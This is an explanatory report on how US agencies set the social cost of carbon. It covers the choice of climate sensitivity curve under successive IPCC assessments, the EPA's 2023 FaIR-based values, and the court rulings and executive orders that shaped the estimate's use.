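The Working Group had fitted its 2010 curve to a middle value and a likely range, and AR5 supplied only the range. The obvious shortcut was to keep the median at 3 °C and stretch the two-thirds range down to 1.5 °C. Oddly, this would probably have raised the SCC slightly. A Roe-Baker curve has to be wider to spread two-thirds of its probability over the larger range, and much of the extra width goes to the top:

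| | 2010 curve | Refitted, median still 3 °C | AR5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1.5 to 4.5 °C | 78 percent | 67 percent | more than 66 percent |
| Chance of more than 6 °C | 9 percent | 14 percent | less than 10 percent |
| Mean | 3.5 °C | 3.6 °C | not given |
| 95th percentile | 7.1 °C | 8.0 °C | not given |

The refitted curve breaks the IPCC's new limit at 6 °C. The 2010 curve satisfies all three statements without any change.

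To avoid the problem, the group could have lowered the median or put more than two-thirds of the probability inside the range, but AR5 gave no guide to how much. The log-normal curve shows how much freedom that left. The four versions below have the same spread as the group's log-normal candidate from 2010, without the cut-off at 10 °C, and all of them fit AR5:

| Median, °C | Chance below 1 °C | Chance of 1.5 to 4.5 °C | Chance above 6 °C | Mean, °C | 95th percentile, °C |
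|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 4.9 percent | 73 percent | 0.4 percent | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| 2.5 | 1.4 percent | 81 percent | 1.8 percent | 2.7 | 5.0 |
| 3.0 | 0.4 percent | 78 percent | 4.9 percent | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| 3.5 | 0.1 percent | 70 percent | 9.9 percent | 3.8 | 7.0 |

Lowering the median from 3 °C to 2 °C lowers the mean by a third, and the average SCC in DICE is roughly proportional to the mean. Anyone repeating the 2010 procedure would have had to choose the median themselves, and that choice would have determined a good part of the SCC estimate.

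### Why the Working Group kept its curve

The May 2013 update came out four months before AR5, so the group could not have used the new range. But AR5 was out by the time OMB invited public comments in November 2013. OMB received 140 distinct submissions, plus more than 39,000 form letters supporting the update.

In its July 2015 response, the group agreed that it should revise the ECS curve periodically. It said the curve should come from a synthesis of all the evidence, like the IPCC's, because picking a single study, whether from the high end, the low end or the middle, would leave out relevant information. Many commenters had pointed to a 2013 study by Otto and colleagues, with a best estimate of 2.0 °C and a 5th to 95th percentile range of 1.2 to 3.9 °C. The group replied that the IPCC had already considered it. AR5 cites the study in two chapters, and eight of the study's authors had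 worked on one of those chapters. Other commenters wanted a higher mean because climate models leave out some poorly understood feedbacks. The group said it would ask the National Academies for advice before changing anything, and named an AR5 curve as one option.

This is a good answer to the people who wanted Otto's curve, but it doesn't explain why the group kept using AR4 after the IPCC had published a newer synthesis in AR5. The lack of a finished curve to copy in AR5 doesn't explain it either, because AR4 also lacked one.

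The group did correct two errors that month, which changed the central value for 2020 to $42. DICE had stopped one year too early, and the PAGE results were in 2008 dollars instead of 2007 dollars. In August 2016 the Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon kept the curve again, and could now cite the National Academies' interim report, *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon* (2016), which advised against changing the curve.

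### The critics' curves

Michaels and Knappenberger (2014), of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Working Group's curve "no longer scientifically defensible". They compared it with the average of 16 estimates published since the start of 2011:

| | 5th percentile, °C | Median, °C | 95th percentile, °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group | 1.72 | 3.0 | 7.14 |
| Average of 16 recent estimates | 1.1 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

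Their best argument applied the group's own reasoning to newer studies. In 2010 the group had preferred Roe-Baker partly because its 95th percentile was close to the average of 21 earlier studies. By the same test, the newer studies implied a 95th percentile half as high. They also noted that the group had been more confident than the IPCC in ruling out low values, and that AR5 had since lowered the range.

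Several of the 16 estimates, however, rely on the same recent temperature record, so their average is weaker evidence than an average of 16 independent results would be. Michaels and Knappenberger also dismissed a 2014 study by Sherwood and colleagues that favoured a high ECS, arguing that the most sensitive models had overpredicted recent warming. The IPCC had considered much of the same literature and still put the top of its likely range a full degree above their 95th percentile.

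They cited two recalculations of the SCC. Dayaratna and Kreutzer ran DICE with the curve from Otto and colleagues, and the SCC fell by 42 percent at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, 41 percent at 3 percent and 35 percent at 5 percent. Waldhoff and colleagues had lowered the mean ECS in FUND from 3 to 2 °C, which cut the SCC by 60 percent, from $8 to $3 a ton in 1995 dollars.

Dayaratna, McKitrick and Kreutzer later used an ECS curve that Nicholas Lewis and the climate scientist Judith Curry had estimated from historical observations. According to their abstract, which Curry reprinted in her blog post *Assessment of Approaches to Updating the Social Cost of Carbon*, the average SCC fell by 30 to 50 percent in DICE, depending on the discount rate, and by more than 80 percent in FUND. The drop was probably larger in FUND because that model shows a net gain from moderate warming, so with a low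 ECS the gains last longer and offset more of the later damage.

The abstract covers only two of the three models, so these percentages can't be applied directly to the official value. The averages for 2020 at a discount rate of 3 percent were then about $68 in PAGE, $38 in DICE and $19 in FUND. As a rough estimate, if the DICE average fell by 40 percent and the FUND average by 80 percent, the central value would drop from $42 to about $31 with PAGE unchanged, or to about $22 if PAGE also fell by 40 percent. A drop of about $11 to $20 would be comparable to the $17 that the new model versions added in 2013.

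### Objections to estimates from observed warming

Estimates like those of Otto or Lewis and Curry start from the planet's energy budget. They extend the earlier aerosol example by subtracting the heat that still goes into the ocean. The planet has already balanced the rest of the push by warming and radiating more heat to space:

ECS = 4 × warming so far / (push − heat going into the ocean)

In an invented example, the planet warms by 0.75 °C under a push of 2 units, with 0.5 units going into the ocean. It therefore sheds 2 more units of heat for each degree it warms, and ECS is 2 °C.

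The formula assumes that this rate stays the same. The National Academies say it may change, because clouds and the geographical pattern of warming change as the oceans slowly warm. If the planet eventually loses only 1.5 units per degree, ECS is 4 / 1.5, or 2.7 °C. The energy budget therefore gives an "effective" sensitivity, which can differ from the true long-run value. In 2010, Winton and colleagues compared the two in 22 global climate models and found that, when CO2 had doubled, the effective value was lower in 17 of them.

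So the critics' curves may be too low, possibly by a lot. But no observation establishes how far off they are, and the main evidence that they are too low comes from the climate models whose results the critics doubt. Curry accepted that the two methods disagreed and proposed using two ECS curves, one from climate models and one from the most reliable historical estimates. That would at least have shown regulators how much the disagreement mattered.

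The objection also matters less for the SCC than for ECS itself. Discounting gives most weight to the coming decades, and a curve that underestimates the final warming could still be accurate for those decades.

### Four measures of climate response

The National Academies describe four ways to measure how temperature responds to CO2:

- **Equilibrium climate sensitivity**, the long-run measure, applies only once the whole ocean has adjusted, which takes many centuries or even a couple of millennia.
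- **Transient climate response (TCR)** is the warming at the moment CO2 doubles if it has risen by 1 percent a year. Doubling takes 70 years, and modellers average the temperature over years 61 to 80.
- **Transient climate response to emissions (TCRE)** is the warming per trillion tons of carbon emitted, measured over decades.
- **The initial pulse-adjustment timescale** is the time from a sudden burst of emissions to the peak of the warming it causes.

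ECS is the least useful of these over periods shorter than a century. The committee notes that in a very simple climate model, if an ECS of 3 °C goes with a TCR of 2 °C, doubling ECS to 6 °C raises TCR only to 2.8 °C, which is 40 percent more warming after 70 years.

The other two measures, TCRE and the pulse timescale, are closer to the SCC calculation, which adds an extra block of emissions. If TCRE is 1.8 °C per trillion tons of carbon, a billion tons of CO2 (0.27 billion tons of carbon) adds about 0.0005 °C. The pulse timescale determines how soon that warming arrives, and therefore how heavily analysts discount the damage.

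### Why the National Academies advised waiting

The Working Group had asked whether it should refit the curve to AR5, or use a different type of curve, before a full review. The committee advised against both. DICE, PAGE and FUND each turn ECS into warming in a different way, so a better ECS curve would not necessarily give better temperature estimates. The committee also considered that a quick update would take staff time away from lasting improvements.

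The National Academies committee considered the change from AR4 to AR5 small compared with the other uncertainties in the SCC. It attributed the change mainly to assumptions about how the climate adjusts over many centuries, which scientists still disputed. It recommended instead that the interagency group consider a common climate module for all three models, and test it against the large climate models for both a single pulse of emissions and long emissions paths. The committee's final report in 2017 developed this idea.

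This reasoning is convincing on the method, but it doesn't show that the official values were about right. The IPCC had also become more confident that TCR, the measure the committee considered more relevant, was not above 3 °C. AR4 had put the chance of a higher value at less than 10 percent, and AR5 put it at less than 5 percent. *Abnormal climate response of the DICE IAM* (2016), a post on Curry's blog, likewise focuses on how DICE warms over time, but concludes that a fault in this response inflates the SCC, and makes the same claim about FUND and PAGE. Curry agreed with the committee that TCR was the better measure, but was "gobsmacked" that it seemed content with the existing ECS values.

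The committee criticized how the group presented its results. The four official values included a 95th percentile but no low percentile, and the committee asked for low and high values to be given equal prominence at each discount rate. In August 2016 the group kept the four values but added a section on uncertainty and a chart showing the 5th to 95th percentile range for each discount rate.

### Was the decision defensible?

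Keeping the curve was scientifically defensible because it still fitted the IPCC's statement, no replacement median was available, and a mechanical refit could have moved the result in either direction. Not all the critics wanted a lower number. *Comments on the U.S. Social Cost of Carbon*, a submission on the EPA's power plant rule, argued that the official values were significant underestimates.

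The decision is harder to defend as procedure. ECS was one of the few inputs that the group set itself instead of leaving to the modellers. Nordhaus had revised ECS in the 2010 version of DICE, for example, but the group's curve overrode his value. Only the group could update that curve. In 2013 it had accepted new model versions that raised the central estimate of the social cost of carbon, and it then waited for outside advice on a change that many expected to lower it. The group was consistent in accepting the modellers' published changes and leaving its own inputs alone, but to a sceptic it looked like choosing the updates that raised the estimate.

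A sensitivity test would have helped a good deal. In 2010 the group had published the percentiles of four candidate curves, and in 2015 it could have run the models with two or three curves that fitted AR5 and published the results beside the official values. Its response to comments contains no such numbers for ECS, so readers who wanted to know how a lower curve would change the SCC had to rely largely on calculations by the SCC's opponents. The group had also justified its curve by the IPCC's authority, so people could understand the complaint without knowing climate science. Michaels and Knappenberger repeated it in a later comment on an Energy Department rule for commercial boilers, pointing out that the July 2015 revision had not changed the ECS curve either.

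## Replacing the fitted curve with a climate emulator

In 2016, the National Academies committee advised against refitting the ECS curve. Its final report a year later proposed replacing the curve with a small climate model that could pass published tests, and recommended that the government build the SCC from separate modules. The EPA followed this advice in 2023. It drew from 2,237 versions of a climate model that researchers had already tuned for the IPCC's latest assessment, instead of fitting a curve to the IPCC's words. Its central value for a ton emitted in 2020 was $190.

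### Separate modules and a tested climate model

The National Academies divided the calculation into four modules. The first projects population, output and emissions, the second turns emissions into warming and sea level rise, the third turns those into dollars of damage, and the fourth discounts the damage. Every damage function now receives the same warming, whereas DICE, PAGE and FUND had each calculated their own.

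For the climate module, the National Academies wanted a model simple enough for others to reproduce, able to include gases other than CO2, and consistent with the large climate models. A small model of this kind is called a climate emulator. The committee described several experiments for testing one:

- **Raise CO2 by 1 percent a year.** After the first decade or so, the temperature should climb in a nearly straight line.
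- **Quadruple CO2 at once.** The planet should warm quickly for a decade or two, then slowly for centuries.
- **Track the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air.** It should start near 45 percent and rise as the land and oceans absorb less.
- **Compare warming with total emissions.** The two should rise roughly in proportion, up to about 2,000 billion tons of carbon.
- **Add a sudden pulse of 100 billion tons of carbon.** The extra warming should peak within two decades and then last for centuries.

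The pulse test most closely resembles the SCC calculation. The committee treated a match with real or projected emissions only as a final check, because a small model can reproduce past temperatures for the wrong reasons, such as too high a sensitivity offset by too much cooling from aerosols.

All three older models lacked the fast part of the temperature response. DICE also left out the effect of warming on the carbon cycle. According to EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), a later comparison by Dietz and colleagues found that all three initially warmed too slowly after a pulse of CO2. Two centuries after the pulse, temperatures were too high in FUND and the 2016 version of DICE, and too low in PAGE.

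The post on Judith Curry's blog argued that faulty warming responses inflated the SCC in all three models. The comparison gives this some support for DICE and FUND, but only for warming in the distant future. Their slow early warming lowered the SCC, and discounting gives the early decades more weight.

### The IPCC's range in 2021

The IPCC published the physical science part of its Sixth Assessment Report (AR6) in August 2021. For the first time since 1979, the top of the likely range moved:

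| | Central value | Likely | Outer limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AR4, 2007 | about 3 °C | 2 to 4.5 °C | very likely above 1.5 °C |
| AR5, 2013 | none | 1.5 to 4.5 °C | extremely unlikely below 1 °C, very unlikely above 6 °C |
| AR6, 2021 | 3 °C | 2.5 to 4 °C | very likely 2 to 5 °C |

AR6 also called it virtually certain that ECS exceeds 1.5 °C, and said that values above 5 °C could not yet be ruled out.

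For the evidence behind the narrower range, the EPA points to an assessment by Sherwood and colleagues (2020), which the IPCC cites. They combined studies of feedbacks such as clouds, the warming since the nineteenth century, and evidence from past climates. An invented example shows why this narrows the range. Suppose ECS can only be 2, 3 or 5 °C, and all three are equally probable at first. The first three rows give the relative chance of seeing each kind of evidence if that value is true:

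| | 2 °C | 3 °C | 5 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback studies | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recent warming | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Past climates | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Probability after combining | 18 percent | 73 percent | 9 percent |

Each kind of evidence alone leaves a 20 to 25 percent probability for 5 °C, and together they reduce it to 9 percent. If the feedback studies and the evidence from past climates shared the same error, and so counted as one piece of evidence, the combined figure would be 14 percent. AR4 raised this kind of overlap as a concern when it declined to merge the published curves.

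### What a "very likely" range adds

AR4 set no limit on how far a curve could stretch above 4.5 °C. Under AR6, a curve could still put 30 percent of its probability above 4 °C, the top of the likely range, but less than 10 percent above 5 °C, so more than 20 percent would have to fall between 4 and 5 °C.

If we repeat the 2010 procedure with AR6's median of 3 °C and two-thirds chance of 2.5 to 4 °C, the 95th percentile is about 4.8 °C with a Roe-Baker curve and 4.4 °C with a log-normal one. In 2010 the same two types of curve gave 7.1 and 6.0 °C. Most of this change comes from the narrower likely range. We can also check the new curves against AR6's very likely range of 2 to 5 °C, a check the Working Group never had. Both pass, with about 94 percent of their probability in that range.

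The Working Group's old curve is not compatible with AR6. By the earlier fit, it puts only about 41 percent of its probability in AR6's likely range and 72 percent in the very likely range. The best argument for keeping the curve was that it was compatible with AR5, but that argument no longer held after AR6 was published in August 2021.

AR6 doesn't say how much of the probability outside the range lies below it and how much above. The EPA treats 2 and 5 °C as the 5th and 95th percentiles, which is a natural reading but not the only one. It also notes that AR6 doesn't specify whether its "best estimate" is a mode, a median or a mean.

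### How FaIR works

The EPA chose an emulator called FaIR, short for Finite Amplitude Impulse Response. Richard Millar, Zeb Nicholls and Myles Allen developed it at Oxford from a method in AR5, and the National Academies had used an early version to show that a model could meet their criteria. FaIR has three main steps, which the National Academies set out as equations.

The first step calculates how much CO2 stays in the air. FaIR divides each year's emissions among four pools, which drain at different speeds:

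change in pool i per year = aᵢ × emissions − Rᵢ / (α × τᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the share of new emissions that enters pool i, Rᵢ is the amount in it, and τᵢ is its normal draining time. The pools are a way to account for CO2 in the air, so none represents a particular forest or ocean. The factor α slows the draining as the planet warms and as the land and oceans fill with carbon.

FaIR sets α using iIRF100, the fraction of a CO2 pulse still in the air, added up over a hundred years. In the committee's example, iIRF100 is 53 years for a pulse released at 389 parts per million of CO2, so on average 53 percent of the pulse is in the air during the first century. Each further degree of warming adds 4.5 years, and each further 100 billion tons of carbon in the land and oceans adds 2 years, so a ton emitted later stays in the air longer.

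In the second step, FaIR converts the CO2 level into extra heating. Each doubling of CO2 adds the same amount, and FaIR then adds the effects of other gases and aerosols.

The third step converts heating into temperature. FaIR splits the warming into a fast part, which closes about 63 percent of its remaining gap in 4 years, and a slow part, which takes 229 years to do the same. (These are the committee's illustrative values.) By year 70 of a 1 percent annual rise in CO2, when modellers measure the transient climate response (TCR), about 94 percent of the fast part has appeared, but only 14 percent of the slow part:

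ECS = fast part + slow part

TCR = 0.94 × fast part + 0.14 × slow part

With AR6's best estimates of 3 °C for ECS and 1.8 °C for TCR, the fast part is 1.7 °C and the slow part is 1.3 °C.

### Drawing everything together

Suppose a modeller raises ECS from 3 to 5 °C. Increasing the fast and slow parts of the warming response in proportion raises TCR from 1.8 to 3 °C, well above AR6's very likely range of 1.2 to 2.4 °C. Increasing only the slow part raises TCR to about 2.1 °C, which is inside the range. Both versions have the same ECS, but the first produces far more warming this century and therefore a higher SCC.

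The Working Group had sampled only ECS and let each model determine the rest of the climate response. The National Academies warned that this implicitly sets a distribution for TCR, which may conflict with observed warming.

FaIR's calibration for AR6 deals with this problem by keeping whole sets of values together. Modellers looked for sets that agreed with observations, including past temperatures, the heat going into the ocean and the CO2 level. AR6 then compared the resulting distributions with its own assessed ranges for ECS and TCR. The calibration produced 2,237 sets. In a set with a high ECS, the ocean typically takes up more heat, so the model still reproduces the temperatures of the past century.

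For each run, the computer picks one of these sets at random, which fixes ECS, TCR and the behaviour of the carbon cycle together. These are the resulting ECS values in °C, with those of other emulators that the EPA considered:

| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working Group's curve, 2010 | 1.72 | 3.00 | 7.14 |
| FaIR 1.6.2, used by the EPA | 2.05 | 2.95 | 5.03 |
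| MAGICC 7 | 1.93 | 2.97 | 4.83 |
| Hector 2.5 | 1.84 | 2.85 | 5.45 |
| FaIR 2.0.0 | 1.94 | 3.24 | 6.59 |
| AR6 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 5.00 |

FaIR 2.0.0 is a newer version of the same model, but its developers had calibrated it to historical data and not yet to AR6. Its 95th percentile is about 1.6 °C higher than that of the version the EPA used. So an emulator doesn't produce a thin upper tail by itself. Much of the narrowing comes from calibrating the emulator to the IPCC's judgement about all the evidence.

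### What the agency still decides

In 2010, government officials chose the type of curve, the meaning of "most likely", the probability inside the range and the cut-off at 10 °C. With FaIR, climate scientists outside the agency settle the equivalent questions when they calibrate the model, and anyone can download and inspect the code. The change brings more expertise and independence, but it also places an important judgement in a calibration that few readers of a regulation will examine.

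The committee's 2017 illustration shows how much such a judgement can matter. The National Academies observed that the ranges AR5 called "likely" were closer to 90 percent ranges in most of the underlying studies, because the IPCC had lowered its stated confidence to allow for errors that all the models might share. The committee therefore put 90 percent of its example distribution inside AR5's likely range for TCR, then advised readers to treat the resulting 90 percent ranges as only "likely". The Working Group, by contrast, had put two-thirds of its probability inside the IPCC's likely range. The committee accepted that other readings were defensible, but wanted the government to state its reading openly and consult the IPCC's authors about it. It also suggested that officials tell the IPCC which measures they needed, since AR5 had given ranges for ECS and TCR but no joint distribution.

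The agency also has to choose the emulator. The EPA preferred FaIR to MAGICC because MAGICC's code is not public, and to Hector because nobody had yet calibrated Hector to AR6. These reasons are sensible, but they concern transparency and timing more than which model is most accurate.

Calibration to past data cannot capture some processes well. FaIR leaves out methane frozen under the sea floor, and how well it reflects thawing permafrost is uncertain. The EPA cites another study by Dietz and colleagues, who estimated that eight such tipping points together would raise the expected SCC by about 25 percent. The agency left this increase out of its values pending further research. Weitzman had raised a similar concern about thawing soils in 2009.

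Outside the climate module, officials choose the emissions projections, the damage functions and the discount rates. The EPA took its projections from Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington. These projections, which replace the five equally weighted scenarios of 2010, come with probabilities based partly on surveys of experts. Cropper, a peer reviewer quoted in the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), said the new estimates met all of the Academies' short-term recommendations.

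### The 2023 values

The EPA combined FaIR with three damage modules and ran each combination 10,000 times. DSCIM, from the Climate Impact Lab, builds up damage from local data. GIVE, developed with Resources for the Future, adds up damage country by country. The third module is a formula that Howard and Sterner fitted to many published studies. For a ton of CO2 emitted in 2020, in 2020 dollars, the EPA reports:

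| Near-term discount rate | 2.5 percent | 2 percent | 1.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSCIM | $110 | $190 | $330 |
| GIVE | $120 | $190 | $310 |
| Howard and Sterner | $120 | $200 | $370 |
| Average, used in regulations | $120 | $190 | $340 |

The similar totals from DSCIM and GIVE are partly a coincidence, which makes their agreement less reassuring. For a ton emitted in 2030, at a 2 percent discount rate, the total is $233 in DSCIM and $219 in GIVE. But agriculture accounts for $4 in DSCIM and $103 in GIVE, while health accounts for $179 and $104. DSCIM also includes $47 for lost labour productivity, which GIVE leaves out.

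The discount rate is no longer a fixed number. It follows a formula based on Frank Ramsey's work:

discount rate = ρ + η × growth in consumption per person

ρ is the rate at which people discount the future just because it is later, and η measures how much less an extra dollar is worth to someone richer. For a near-term discount rate of 2 percent, ρ is 0.2 percent and η is 1.24. If consumption grows by 1.5 percent a year, $100 of damage a century from now is worth about $13 today. If it grows by 0.5 percent a year, the same damage is worth about $44.

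Damage in a poor future therefore counts for more, which builds some aversion to risk into the average. The EPA could then drop the separate 95th percentile value that the Working Group had published. The EPA warned that its values for η might still be too low to reflect people's aversion to risk, since some economists suggest values from 2 to 10.

### How much came from climate science

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, introduced the GIVE model and got an average of $185 a ton, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of $44 to $413. They started from the 2016 version of DICE and replaced its parts in stages:

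| Change | SCC afterwards | Increase | Share of the total increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $44 | | |
| New climate model, economic and emissions projections, and discounting method, at 3 percent | $59 | $15 | 11 percent |
| New damage functions | $80 | $21 | 15 percent |
| Discount rate lowered from 3 to 2 percent | $185 | $105 | 74 percent |

The $15 step combines the change of climate model with two other changes, so the model's own contribution could be smaller than $15 or, if the others partly cancelled it, larger. FaIR's mean ECS is 3.18 °C, compared with 3.50 °C for the Working Group's curve, and by the rough rule for DICE this difference alone would lower the average SCC by about 9 percent. But FaIR also projects faster warming after a pulse of emissions, which raises the present value of the damage.

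The shares also depend on the order of the steps. The EPA notes that GIVE with the old DICE damage function gives $152 at a 2 percent discount rate. If the discount rate had changed before the damage functions, it would have added $93 (66 percent of the increase) and the damage functions $33 (23 percent). In either order, the lower discount rate accounts for roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the increase.

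Rennert and colleagues justify the lower rate by the fall in real interest rates over recent decades and by a survey of economists. These grounds are reasonable but unrelated to the climate. Someone who accepted all the new science and kept a 3 percent rate would get $80 a ton, still well above the $51 the government was using at the time.

The wider literature shows a similar mixture. Tol (2021), in *Estimates of the social cost of carbon have increased over time*, collected 5,791 estimates from 201 papers. He attributed their upward trend partly to lower discount rates and partly to more pessimistic results in the better studies, although several of his simpler tests found no significant trend. The newer *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds that raising ρ by one percentage point lowers the SCC by $112 per ton of carbon, or about $31 per ton of CO2.

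DICE shows that the choice of emulator does little to settle the SCC. A trial version of its 2023 update used an early form of FaIR for the climate, according to *Climate uncertainty impacts on optimal mitigation pathways and social cost of carbon* (2023). Yet *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, which presents the DICE-2023 results, puts the SCC for 2020 at $66 in its baseline, about a third of the EPA's central value.

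Critics still object to the climate input. Frei, Dayaratna and Gae (2025), in *Calculating the "Social Cost of Carbon" with the GIVE Model*, tested GIVE with different discount rates, time horizons and climate sensitivities, and found the results so sensitive to these assumptions that users could easily manipulate them. The results are sensitive, as the table above shows for the discount rate, but for ECS the charge of manipulation is weaker than it was against the Working Group. A user can still replace FaIR's 2,237 sets with a lower or higher distribution, but would have to explain why it departs from the IPCC's assessment. AR6 offers no similar benchmark for the discount rate, where a change of one percentage point more than doubles GIVE's result.

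## How the numbers fared in rules, courts and changes of government

By 2016, US agencies had used the official SCC values in almost a hundred regulations. Over the next three changes of government, the central value fell from about $50 a ton to between $1 and $7, rose to $51, and was then withdrawn without a replacement. None of these changes involved a new reading of the IPCC's range for climate sensitivity, and the main court rulings on the SCC did not examine the Working Group's curve.

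### A rule for shop refrigerators

In March 2014 the Department of Energy set new efficiency standards for commercial refrigerators and freezers. Its staff estimated how much electricity the standards would save over the lifetime of all equipment sold in a 30-year period, and how many tons of CO2 emissions that would prevent each year. They valued those tons at the SCC, as in the 2009 vending machine rule.

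E&E News' *Court rules for DOE, upholding Obama's social cost of carbon* gives the official values at the time of the later court ruling as $50 a ton for 2030 and $69 for 2050. Avoiding a million tons in 2030 would therefore be worth $50 million that year, or about $31 million when discounted to 2014 at 3 percent a year. Avoiding a million tons in 2050 would be worth about $24 million, also discounted to 2014.

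The climate benefits probably did not decide whether the refrigerator rule went ahead. According to the court opinion in *Zero Zone, Inc. v. United States Department of Energy*, the department estimated that buyers of the equipment would gain between $4.93 billion and $11.74 billion after paying for it, while manufacturers would lose between $93.9 million and $165 million. Even the lowest gain is about 30 times the highest loss, so the standards would pay for themselves even if CO2 did no harm. The SCC could still have influenced which of five levels of strictness the department chose.

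The department estimated larger climate benefits for a later rule on home furnaces. It put them at $16.2 billion and added them to the savings it claimed for consumers, according to Lewis and Lieberman (2024) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposes such rules.

### What the court reviewed in Zero Zone

Zero Zone, a small manufacturer of commercial refrigerators, and two trade associations challenged the 2014 rule in the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, and lost in August 2016. In cases like this, judges ask whether the agency's decision was "arbitrary and capricious". An agency passes if it considered the relevant factors and gave a reasonable explanation, even if the judges would have decided differently.

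The manufacturers argued first that the department had no authority to count climate benefits. The law behind the standards requires the department to consider the nation's need to conserve energy, and the judges had "no doubt" that this allowed it to include the SCC.

The manufacturers also called the SCC estimate "irredeemably flawed". They relied on a letter from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which had complained that:

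- the government had not said exactly who worked on the estimate
- nobody had peer-reviewed the inputs to the models
- the damage functions were arbitrary.

The judges acknowledged that the department had not answered these points one by one, but they accepted its reply as adequate. The department had admitted that the estimates had limitations, cited letters from supporters, and referred to the Working Group's 2010 report and to federal guidance on peer review.

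The judges did not mention climate sensitivity or discuss individual inputs, though the complaint about peer review could have covered the ECS curve, one of the inputs the Working Group had set itself. The ruling therefore doesn't show that the curve was right, or that a detailed challenge to it would have failed. Three months later, Michaels and Knappenberger (2016) brought such a challenge to the department, objecting to the ECS values behind a proposed rule for walk-in coolers.

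The manufacturers also said it was inconsistent to compare 30 years of costs with climate benefits that last for centuries. The department replied that it compared the cost of avoiding a ton in a given year with the value of avoiding that ton in the same year. This answer is sound, because the SCC for 2030 already includes all the later damage from a ton emitted in 2030.

The manufacturers also objected to comparing worldwide benefits with costs in the United States. The judges found the comparison reasonable because CO2 released in the United States affects the climate everywhere, and because the manufacturers had identified no costs abroad that the department had left out.

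### Why zero was arbitrary

The Ninth Circuit's 2008 ruling in *Center for Biological Diversity v. NHTSA* had dealt with the opposite choice, a value of zero. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), part of the Department of Transportation, had set fuel economy standards for light trucks. According to the ruling, the agency had put dollar values on other side effects of driving, including crashes, noise and some air pollution, but said that published estimates for CO2 varied so widely that the benefit of reducing emissions was "too uncertain" to value.

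This mattered because NHTSA used the dollar totals to set the standards. It added fuel-saving technologies to its model until the cost of the next one equaled its benefits. Suppose a technology costs $100 per truck, saves $95 of fuel and prevents $10 of climate damage. The agency would reject it if it valued CO2 at zero but accept it if it counted the $10.

The judges held that the failure to value CO2 was arbitrary and capricious. LexPlug's *Center for Biological Diversity v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* summarises their reasoning that, although the exact value was uncertain, the evidence supported a range of reasonable values that excluded zero. The judges did not choose a value from that range. Together, the two rulings meant that an agency that valued other effects could not use uncertainty as a reason to value CO2 at zero, but judges were unlikely to object to a reasonably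 explained estimate.

### The reversals of 2017 and 2021

In March 2017 President Trump signed Executive Order 13783, which disbanded the Working Group and withdrew its documents. The order required agencies that still put a dollar value on emissions to follow the 2003 version of the White House's Circular A-4, which focuses on effects on people in the United States and recommends 3 and 7 percent as the usual discount rates.

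The EPA then recalculated the SCC with the same three models and the same ECS curve, but counted only damage in the United States. PAGE and FUND have separate US results, but DICE has only a global one, so the EPA took 10 percent of it. The new values were roughly $7 a ton at a discount rate of 3 percent and $1 at 7 percent.

The argument for a domestic value is that Americans pay for US rules, so the analysis should count only what Americans gain. One argument against it is reciprocity. Suppose a ton of CO2 does $50 of damage, spread equally over ten countries. If each country counts only its own $5, it rejects a measure that costs $20 a ton. If all ten adopted the measure and cut one ton each, every country would pay $20 and avoid $50 of damage. Another argument is that the models leave out most of the ways damage abroad reaches the United States, such as through trade and migration.

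In at least one case, *California v. Bernhardt* (2020), a federal district judge faulted the Interior Department for using a domestic-only value for methane. That dispute was also about geography, not climate science. The Institute for Policy Integrity's *Joint Comments on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* cites the case alongside *Zero Zone*.

President Biden re-established the Working Group on his first day in office in January 2021. A month later, the group restored the old central value, adjusted for inflation from $42 to $51. The group also restored the 2010 ECS curve, which no longer fitted the IPCC's range after AR6 narrowed that range six months later. According to Lewis and Lieberman, the Energy Department relied on the 2021 values until it proposed a change in 2024, so the furnace rule's $16.2 billion also depended on the 2010 curve.

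Two groups of states sued over the restored values. In the first case, ten states led by Louisiana persuaded a federal district judge to bar the administration from using the values (Otum, Pujari and Kelsh, 2022, *Despite Carbon Cost Win, Biden Climate Plans Still At Risk*). The Fifth Circuit suspended that order, and on 26 May 2022 the Supreme Court declined to reinstate it. The Fifth Circuit dismissed the case in 2023.

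States led by Missouri lost the other case in October 2022. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that the ruling supported the administration's argument that states cannot sue until an agency uses the SCC in an actual decision. Both cases failed over whether the states could sue, so neither court had to decide whether $51 was a good estimate.

### How much geography and discounting changed

The 2017 values allow an unusually clean comparison because officials changed the geographic scope and the discount rate but kept the ECS curve. The first three rows show official values for a ton emitted in 2020. The last two rows use rough estimates, from earlier sections, of the effect of a different curve. The ratios are approximate because the dollar years differ slightly and the $1 is rounded.

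| What changes | Before | After | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope, from the world to the United States, at 3 percent | $51 | $7 | 7 |
| Discount rate, from 3 to 7 percent, United States only | $7 | $1 | 7 |
| Both | $51 | $1 | about 50 |
| ECS curve, from Roe-Baker to Weibull, in DICE | $28 | $25 | 1.1 |
| ECS curve, from the Working Group's to one based on observed warming | $42 | $22 to $31 | 1.4 to 1.9 |

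Changing the scope and the discount rate lowered the official value about 50-fold, while the lower ECS curves that critics had proposed for years would have cut it by half at most. The scope, meaning whose damage to count, is a question of law and ethics, and the discount rate is partly an ethical question too. Neither change corrected the science, and a better ECS estimate would not have settled either question.

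### The 2025 order and guidance

On 20 January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy*. It disbanded the Working Group for a second time, withdrew its documents and directed the EPA to consider eliminating the SCC from federal decisions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025), some members of Congress questioned whether the method complied with federal guidance, while others thought the estimates were outdated and too low.

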